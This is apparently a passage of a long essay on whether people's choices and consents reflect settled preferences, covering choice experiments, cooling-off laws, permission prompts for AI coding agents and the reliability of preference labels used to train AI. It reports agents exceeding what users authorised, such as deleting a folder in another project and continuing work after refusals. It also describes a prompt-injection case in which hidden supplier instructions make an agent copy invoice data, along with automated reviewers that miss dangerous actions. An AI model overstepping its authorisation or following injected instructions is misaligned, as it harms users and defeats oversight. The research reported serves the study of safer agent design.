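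By the end of the second session, the inconsistency rate had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. Circular choices (A over B, B over C and C over A) fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The students' answers became less noisy, but on average the students didn't become noticeably more cautious or daring. One kind of inconsistency persisted through every round of reconsideration. Students still let their choices depend on what might have happened but hadn't, which they should ignore under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Either they never saw the conflict with the theory or they thought that missed alternatives mattered.

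In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. Participants could let a rule make some choices for them, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each standard rule, while only about 10% accepted the opposite rules, so they weren't agreeing to everything. They then chose between bets, and most broke at least one rule they had accepted. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choice of bet, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

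| Rule that the person had accepted and broken | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept the inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Take the bet with the better chance of winning at least any given amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
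| All six rules together | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The first row is the closest to asking again. People who had chosen differently on two occasions usually treated one of the choices as a mistake, and nobody responded by giving up the rule. This is hard to reconcile with the students in Los Angeles who switched on purpose. Perhaps consistency appeals to people as a principle but matters less to them while they are making a hard choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment can't identify people who like to mix.

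The 37% in the last row probably overstates how often people stand by an inconsistency. More than half of the cases that people left unresolved involve the rule in the fourth row, which is difficult to apply. Without that rule, the share falls to about 29%. Participants may also have got tired. In a version of the experiment that gave them more conflicts to resolve, they left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last, so some of them had evidently stopped reconsidering when asked to.

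Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) are more sceptical in their reanalysis, *Reconsidering mistakes*. For each rule separately, they checked whether people revised their bets more often to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six rules, those in the second and third rows of the table. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule in the second row, and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

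Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for the rule about making the same choice every time. But few people had accepted the opposite rule, so the original experiment recorded only seven violations of it, far too few for a useful comparison. The 79% revision rate still stands, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from a general wish to obey any rule one has accepted.

These experiments had no penalty for inconsistency, unlike the market experiments that Slovic described. People still became more consistent, at least when they could easily see the conflict. But as in those markets, they may have formed a preference rather than uncovered one.

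### Waiting as a second question

Some laws give people time to ask themselves again whether they want what they agreed to. In the European Union, people who buy something online or from a doorstep seller usually have 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. American federal rules give buyers three business days to cancel many doorstep sales. These cooling-off periods are meant for people who agreed under pressure or on impulse.

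Online shoppers return plenty of clothes, but buyers seem to cancel doorstep contracts only rarely. This doesn't show that most of them wanted what they bought, because a cooling-off period makes keeping the contract the default. A buyer's silence is as ambiguous as an employee's silence about a pension plan. A seller who had to get a second yes before delivery would learn more, but would also lose some customers who wanted the product and forgot to reply.

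Medicine sometimes uses the stricter version, in which nothing happens until the wait is over. Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, generally pays for a sterilisation only if the patient signed a consent form at least 30 days before. The wait can be as short as 72 hours in cases such as a premature birth. The federal government introduced these protections in the 1970s, after doctors had sterilised many poor women without proper consent.

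The wait protects women who signed under pressure, but it makes things harder for women who had already made up their minds. A woman who decides late in pregnancy, or whose hospital can't find the form, may be unable to have the operation straight after giving birth, when it is often most convenient. Some of these women become pregnant again before they can arrange it. Women with private insurance don't face the same federal rule, so the burden falls on the group the rule was supposed to protect.

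A delay is therefore easiest to justify when the decision is hard to reverse, many people are likely to change their minds, and waiting does little harm. Deleting the only copy of a dataset is hard to reverse, and waiting to do it usually does little harm, while running a routine test meets none of the three conditions.

### When asking again becomes pressure

Asking again can also wear people down. Suppose that someone doesn't want to grant a request but has a 10% chance of saying yes carelessly each time. If the asker stops at the first yes, the chance of getting one within ten requests is

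$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If each request has an independent 10% chance of getting a yes, the chance of at least one yes reaches 90% after 22 requests. This happens whenever the asker keeps asking until they get a yes, even if they become no more persuasive and the other person no more tired.

The European Commission proposed a limit on this practice in November 2025, in a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. If a person refused consent, the organisation could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. EU governments would shorten this to four months, and neither version is law yet. If each request has a 10% chance of getting a careless yes, someone who sees a banner every day has a 65% chance of agreeing within ten days. With a six-month wait, they would see two requests in a year and have a 19% chance of agreeing to at least one. With a four-month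 wait, they would see three and have a 27% chance. The waits would apply to each organisation separately, though, so a person who visits hundreds of sites would still see many banners.

The same reasoning shows how much a yes is worth as evidence. Let $y$ be the chance that a person who wants to grant a request says yes when asked, and $e$ the smaller chance that a person who doesn't want to says yes carelessly. If the answers are independent, then after $n$ refusals and one yes, the odds that the person wants to grant it are

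$$\text{prior odds} \times \frac{y}{e} \times \left(\frac{1-y}{1-e}\right)^{n}$$

Since $y$ is larger than $e$, the last fraction is below one, so every refusal before the yes lowers the odds. Confirming the yes when asked again multiplies the odds by another $y/e$, which is above one. So a yes after repeated refusals is weaker evidence than a single yes, and a confirmed yes is stronger. The table shows the results if half of people want to grant the request, $y$ is 90% and $e$ is 10%.

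| What the asker knows | Chance that the person wants to grant the request |
|---|---|
| Yes | 90% |
| Yes, then yes again | 99% |
| No, then yes | 50% |
| No, no, then yes | 10% |
| Yes at some point within ten requests, with no record of refusals | 61% |

When software stores only the final answer, an "approved" entry looks the same whether the person agreed at once or gave in at the tenth request. A log of consent should therefore include any earlier refusals.

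The formula assumes that the person's wishes and the request both stay the same. If an agent responds to a refusal by explaining what a command does or offering a safer one, the developer is answering a different question, so the earlier refusal counts for less. Simply rewording the request doesn't have this effect.

A startled refusal is also weaker evidence than a calm one. Suppose that shock makes people who want to agree say no half the time, while 90% of those who don't want to agree still refuse. If a person refuses in shock and then says yes when calm, the chance that they want to agree is 83%, compared with 50% in the table. If they refuse again when calm, the chance is 6%. This supports asking once more after the shock has passed, and not asking again after that.

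When a family refuses organ donation, hospital staff must decide whether to ask again. Judging by the American survey described earlier, asking every such family again would reach some who regret refusing, but more than twice as many would have to refuse a second time while grieving. The smaller Australian study found far less regret, which makes a second approach much harder to defend. Staff could reduce the harm by asking at the first conversation whether the family would like to talk again later, and returning only to those who say yes.

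Confirmation also has a weakness, because the formula assumes that one careless answer doesn't make the next more likely. When an "Are you sure?" box appears straight after a click, people usually answer it out of the same habit that produced the click. Someone who approves 95% of requests without reading them will approve and then confirm about 90% of them, so the second click adds almost no evidence of considered consent unless something has made the person read the request.

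## Do people consider what an AI agent asks them to approve?

Someone who works with an AI agent may answer dozens of approval requests a day. In 2026, several research teams and one large developer tested how carefully people answer them and whether other ways of asking work better.

### How agents ask

Most agents get permission in one of four ways. With permission prompts, the agent asks the person before each action. With plan approval, the agent describes its plan before acting, and the person accepts or rejects the whole plan. With standing rules, the person decides in advance what the agent may always do, what it must ask about and what it may never do. With automated review, a second AI model checks each action and blocks the ones it classes as dangerous, so the person rarely sees a prompt.

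Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the commercial agents asked the user about action after action. When they didn't, an AI reviewer usually decided instead, with little explanation and few controls. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser.

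Twelve of the 21 proposed systems spared users from writing detailed rules, for instance by accepting plain language or by predicting what users would allow. But only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

Considered consent is difficult partly because an agent's task rarely consists of one action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such problems. In one of their examples, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant. The first restaurant now has an address it doesn't need. The agent could ask before every step, but the experts expected that people would stop reading the requests, as they have with cookie banners.

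### What a 97% approval rate means

The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is weak evidence that people have already stopped reading the commands they approve, although Anthropic interprets it that way. If 99 of every 100 commands are safe, a developer who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99%, and one who never reads anything will approve 100%. As with the habitual approver in the drift-diffusion model, a high approval rate is compatible with both.

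Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so general trust in the agent can't fully explain the 97%. But a developer might reject a harmless plan because they want a different design, and would have no such reason to refuse a routine test. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that plans and file edits come with the most information, while the typical prompt in commercial products is a raw, single-line command.

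Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run programs. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. This can be a considered choice, for instance when the computer holds nothing valuable. People who turn prompts off may also still be watching the agent. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often.

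Developers' own accounts suggest that many read permission requests selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain wider powers over the computer, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

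Reading selectively is sensible if people can recognise a dangerous command at a glance. The approval rate doesn't show whether they can.

### Planting a dangerous command

Careful and careless people both approve safe commands, so a test that tells them apart needs a command that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

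Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other counts can be calculated from these figures.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

In this experiment, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

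Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This drop resembles the habituation researchers have found with older software warnings. It could also be partly a selection effect, since testers who approved everything quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often. Either way, fatigue during the session can't explain most of the approvals, because 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

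Developers may well do better than this on their own projects. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A tester who noticed that a command would wipe a database might reasonably have approved it, knowing that the database didn't matter. In the results, that approval would look the same as one from someone who hadn't read or understood the command. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, which even a generally careful person can miss, so the result is evidence about the group but only weak evidence about any individual.

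Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. The company announced these results together with its decision to make auto mode the default on most plans. It chose the dangerous commands and may have chosen ones that its reviewer recognises easily.

Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison isn't fair, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

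Commenting on the results on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

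The experiment leaves little doubt that a click on "approve" can provide almost no evidence that someone has considered a command. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the choice of commands alone to explain. The rate for developers with something to lose is still unknown.

### What the prompt leaves out

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful action if the approval request doesn't contain the relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks normal. To see the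 problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file.

The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen for 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, without indicating whether it was allowed. For instance, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice data.

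| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

As the screens improved, people became slightly more reluctant to approve anything, but that explains little of the result. The gap between approval rates for safe and unsafe requests grew from 37 percentage points to 62, so people got better at telling the two apart.

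Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts is less certain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests when shown the stated consequence than when shown the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

A slow answer isn't necessarily a well-informed one. People who saw the short description typically took 16 seconds, long enough to read a line or two, and still approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Many of them were probably trying to decide but lacked the facts. People who used the log took longest, yet they understood less than those who saw the stated consequence, presumably because they spent some of the extra time working out which earlier steps mattered. A designer who wants considered answers should therefore aim to help people understand the request.

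Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a reason to stay alert. If only one request in a thousand were unsafe, they would probably start to skim the better screens too. Stating the consequence didn't help when the problem depended on several linked steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

People may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong. The volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software behind the screen detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and any it misses never appear on the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to its evidence and recommend testing whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

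Uninformative prompts have also contributed to damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do, with some involving both problems. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. People mostly report failures, so we can't tell from these reports how often prompts work.

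Zhong and colleagues propose that people approve results instead. Their system treats the agent's file changes as provisional until the user sees them and decides whether to keep them. The agent can also inspect the changes and undo its own mistakes. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. It accepted the changes in the other three, but a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the system averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

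A person who approves a result doesn't have to predict what a command will do. But software answered the prompts in these tests, so we don't know how carefully people would read a long list of changes at the end. The method also can't undo some actions, such as an agent reading a password, so the user still has to approve access to sensitive files beforehand.

### Rules set in advance

In principle, people could think about permissions once, when no agent is waiting, and let their rules settle most later cases. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

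People in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In a second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the remaining ten actions to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

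The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything individually and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable.

The rules failed to protect people mainly because they left most decisions open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. They individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Even so, these participants felt as much in control as the other groups did.

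People who had written rules approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Selection could explain part of this gap, because a "never" rule removed the actions that someone was most likely to refuse. It can't explain all of it, because even if people had refused every action that their rules handled automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already done the important thinking, but the experiment can't show this.

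However, people may want an assistant to do some things that go beyond the task. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked let it call the airport to confirm their flight, and some people may have been glad of the offer of $12 travel insurance. People also sometimes contradicted themselves, which is a better sign that their preferences were unsettled. Before the simulation, they had said how an assistant should handle several examples. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to a similar example was later asked to approve an action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. The earlier questions were less specific, so some people may have had good reasons to change their minds.

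People may also have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. A rule against all spending would have blocked the airport ride they needed. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower permissions. For example, when an agent asks to search for prices, the user can allow it to keep searching one project folder, but it must ask again before searching anywhere else.

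Sixteen people tried this system and a conventional one, in which "always allow" covers every future use of a tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with the narrow options and 13.3% with the conventional ones. The narrow permissions let the system approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

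A narrow permission limits the damage more than a broad one does, even if the person grants it reflexively. It also makes the next prompt more meaningful, because that prompt appears only when the agent tries to do something new, but the person still has to read it. The study had 16 participants, so it offers only weak evidence about how people would use the system after months of practice.

### Letting a model decide

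An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has to work out what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the reviewer that saw the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't talk it into approving something. It was instructed to treat anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised until the user said otherwise.

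The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer might take this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Li and colleagues found a much larger gap when they tested auto mode on 50 real agent sessions. By their count, 291 of the agent's 1,435 actions went beyond what the user had previously authorised, and auto mode allowed 285 of them. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project later deleted a folder in another. The researchers don't consider this a defect, because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. They also tested an earlier version, and used their own definition of a boundary,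 which their system was designed to enforce. But the result shows that a reviewer can be good at stopping dangerous commands and still let an agent go beyond what someone has agreed to.

Automated review can also filter the requests a person sees. Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If a person had to approve each one, only one prompt in a thousand would involve a dangerous action. In Anthropic's early tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and caught 83% of those that went too far. At those rates, it would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. If a person saw only these, about one prompt in six would involve a dangerous action, which would give them much more reason to keep reading. About two dangerous actions would go ahead without a person's approval.

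When auto mode blocks an action, by contrast, Claude usually looks for a safer alternative, although it sometimes asks the user. The system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Yan's experiment, the AI reviewer did refer every excessive action to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. Filtering gives people fewer prompts to read, but it doesn't ensure they understand the ones that remain.

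### What the person agrees to

The remedies change what people consent to, as well as how often they do it.

| Remedy | What the person agrees to | How consent can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | The actions that still need approval | Other actions go ahead without a decision |
| Prompts about outcomes | A particular effect | The description is wrong or incomplete |
| Rules set in advance | A category of future actions | The category covers cases the person never imagined |
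| Automated review | Leaving individual decisions to a model | The model misjudges what the person wants |

For a single important action, a prompt that describes the outcome is the most promising option, because it gives people the facts they need to weigh. Such prompts take time to read, so they are practical only if the agent doesn't ask about routine work. Narrow rules and provisional changes can remove many routine questions without giving the agent unlimited authority.

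Anthropic's experiment suggests that automated review offers more protection than a tired person who clicks through every prompt. But the user then consents, at most, to the arrangement rather than to each action. Auto mode is now the default on most plans, so many users will have accepted even the arrangement without thinking about it, though someone can consider it and decide that it suits them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

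Refusals raise a similar problem, because a "deny" button doesn't record how much a person meant to refuse. Someone who won't let an agent open a password file may object only to opening that file, or to any action that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests while an agent was fixing a bug. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

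## Do the comparisons used to train AI record settled preferences?

An agent that misunderstands a refusal usually damages only one project, but a preference label can affect every later user of a chatbot because developers use it to build the reward model. Developers can seldom tell whether a label records a settled preference, since annotators rarely judge the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in two datasets that happen to contain them.

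### Four kinds of answer

The researchers sort annotators' answers into four categories.

| Category | What the answer reflects | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion at all | Very different ratings of the same item, with nothing in it to form a preference about | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever stood out at that moment | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret the answer with care |
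| Measurement artifact | A misread reply or a misunderstood task | Ratings that make no sense, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the question | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's values or tastes | Similar answers over time, across wordings and on related questions | Train on it |

Two further checks are to swap the order of the replies and to compare answers to several questions about the same value.

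None of these checks shows whether annotators understand the task the same way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can be perfectly consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

### Rating the same reply twice

The first dataset comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to chatbots and rate each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants never saw.

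Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two near-identical items. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. They then picked out the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. One annotator scored the same polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of geocaching's rules at 89 and 15. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

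The 19.9% figure is hard to interpret. The researchers measured similarity with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. But only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, people may have scored the replies differently because one was better. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity cut-off to 43,933 pairs and find that 55% are inconsistent, but they don't explain why there are so many more pairs. Perhaps they matched only the prompts. If so, the count includes different models' answers to the same question, which people should rate differently.

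Two ratings of identical replies are not always a fair repeat measurement, because the same sentence can be apt in one conversation and annoying in another. Also, after the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model at once. If the model produced the same text twice, they rated it on two sliders on the same screen.

The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Converse could estimate a rate because his repeat interviews included the people who kept their answers. The researchers also assigned the categories largely by content. They classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. That is reasonable, but it means the 57% partly reflects how much small talk was in the sample.

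People's general wishes seem steadier than their ratings of single replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 of the participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Agreement was probably easier to get this way than by asking again from scratch, since people saw their own words and had often asked for things that few would reject, such as accuracy.

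### Rating the same request in different words

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests and judged that three asked for the same thing in different words. On these three, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% differed by more than 30.

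| Request | Average rating of each version | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0. It is hard to see how a settled view of harm could produce that.

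The averages matter more for training. On the app request, many people changed their rating a lot, but about equally in both directions, so the averages barely differ. On the reactor request, people tended to find the same version worse, and the averages are 15 points apart.

But the two reactor requests may not be equivalent. Li, Mire and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two versions of each. Two similar prompts in PluriHarms may therefore be versions of the same request that the model wrote to differ in harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

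### Are consistent annotators better?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and found that the more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated majority votes by groups of five. According to the paper, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

It is unclear how they arrived at that percentage. An appendix counts 17 flipped prompts, which would be 11% of 150. Another 11 flipped when only the less consistent annotators voted. Together these make 18.7%, so the reported percentage may combine them. Many of the prompts were also borderline by design, and on such prompts any group that is 13 points stricter will flip some verdicts, whether or not it is more careful.

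A larger problem is that the inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of prompts, rather than whether their answers change when a question is repeated. An annotator who rates every request about privacy as harmful will look more consistent than one who distinguishes between asking how a school records grades and asking for a pupil's personal details. This might also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model.

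### How the task changes the label

Studies in which the same people judge the same replies in two formats provide better evidence that labels depend on the task. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students scored replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same replies in pairs, choosing one or saying that neither was better. The two formats gave the same result (A, B or neither) only 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered the answer about as often as changing the person.

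Most of these mismatches were mild. In 28% of cases, one format showed a preference and the other showed none, which can easily happen with a five-point scale. The two formats showed opposite preferences in 12% of cases. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time. Random picks would match 25% of the time.

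Annotators' preferences also depend on what they believe about the task. In an experiment described in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared clips of a simulated self-driving car after watching videos that made the car look safe or unsafe. The videos changed their preferences, although every clip they compared showed legal driving. The change doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because a manoeuvre that is fine for a competent driver can be reckless for a poor one.

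Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed people's labels. Their participants compared routes in a driving game with fixed points for coins, moves and reaching the goal. People can judge a route by the points it has earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. When the researchers trained participants in one of these rules, or showed them the relevant totals, participants' choices came close to following it. Rewording the question alone had a reliable effect only in some cases. The labels changed even though the game's scoring stayed the same. The researchers recommend this as a way to get cleaner data, which makes sense if the developers have chosen the right rule.

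### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice, suggest that annotators reviewing their own choices would miss many mistakes. An annotator who remembered and endorsed each choice could catch them.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw the original face again. Even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed strange, two-thirds of the swaps went undetected.

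People's later choices suggest that they had preferences even when they missed a swap. When they saw the pairs again, they repeated 93% of the choices the experimenter hadn't tampered with. If people without a preference choose at random, Converse's formula implies that about 13% of choices were unsettled, far fewer than the 67% of swaps that went undetected. So most of the undetected swaps must have replaced a face the person would otherwise have chosen again. The second round came soon after the first, and people may have remembered their answers. But in a second experiment, where they repeated 83% of their choices, the same calculation gives 33% unsettled choices, while 74% of swaps went undetected.

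The swap also changed what people chose next. After an undetected swap, they returned to their original choice only 44% of the time. Just looking at the rejected face for longer had a smaller effect. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people infer what they like partly from what they believe they chose. A false report of someone's own choice can therefore change a preference they would otherwise have repeated.

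### Defending the wrong reply

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. Four times per worker, the next page labeled the rejected reply as the worker's choice and asked for a reason. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

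The reasons show that the workers weren't as oblivious as the 91% suggests.

| Reason given after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

In a third of cases, workers gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they apparently remembered it and may not have read the page closely. Nine workers reported no swaps during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. Some may have taken it for a glitch and thought it wasn't their job to complain. Clear cases of people defending a reply they had rejected make up about a fifth of the total.

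Explanations are a poor test of whether someone considered a choice. When workers missed a swap, their reasons were as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. A reason that mentions something found only in the chosen reply is some evidence that the annotator read it, but a generic reason like "Good response. I like it" is not. Asking annotators to state their criteria before they see the replies may work better, because they can't adapt those criteria to the answer. Wu recommends something similar but didn't test it.

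The experiment shows that annotators often fail to recognise a wrong label as wrong, but the 91% is not an error rate for training data. Annotation software stores the original click and doesn't swap it, and the experiment didn't measure how many of those clicks are wrong.

Using AI judges instead of annotators introduces a different weakness. Wu falsely told 15 language models, none of them among today's strongest, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error. But when Wu said the rejected reply was much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

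### Flipping the labels

Wu tested how much bad labels matter by randomly reversing some of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies halved at 16% wrong labels for a small model and at 33% for a larger one.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scores the preferred reply higher on new pairs. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and 4.5 points with 30% flipped, so this check could easily miss the problem.

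The Bradley–Terry rule predicts most of this. If a share $p$ of labels would favour reply A and someone flips a random fraction $f$ of them, the share that favours A becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1-2f)\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

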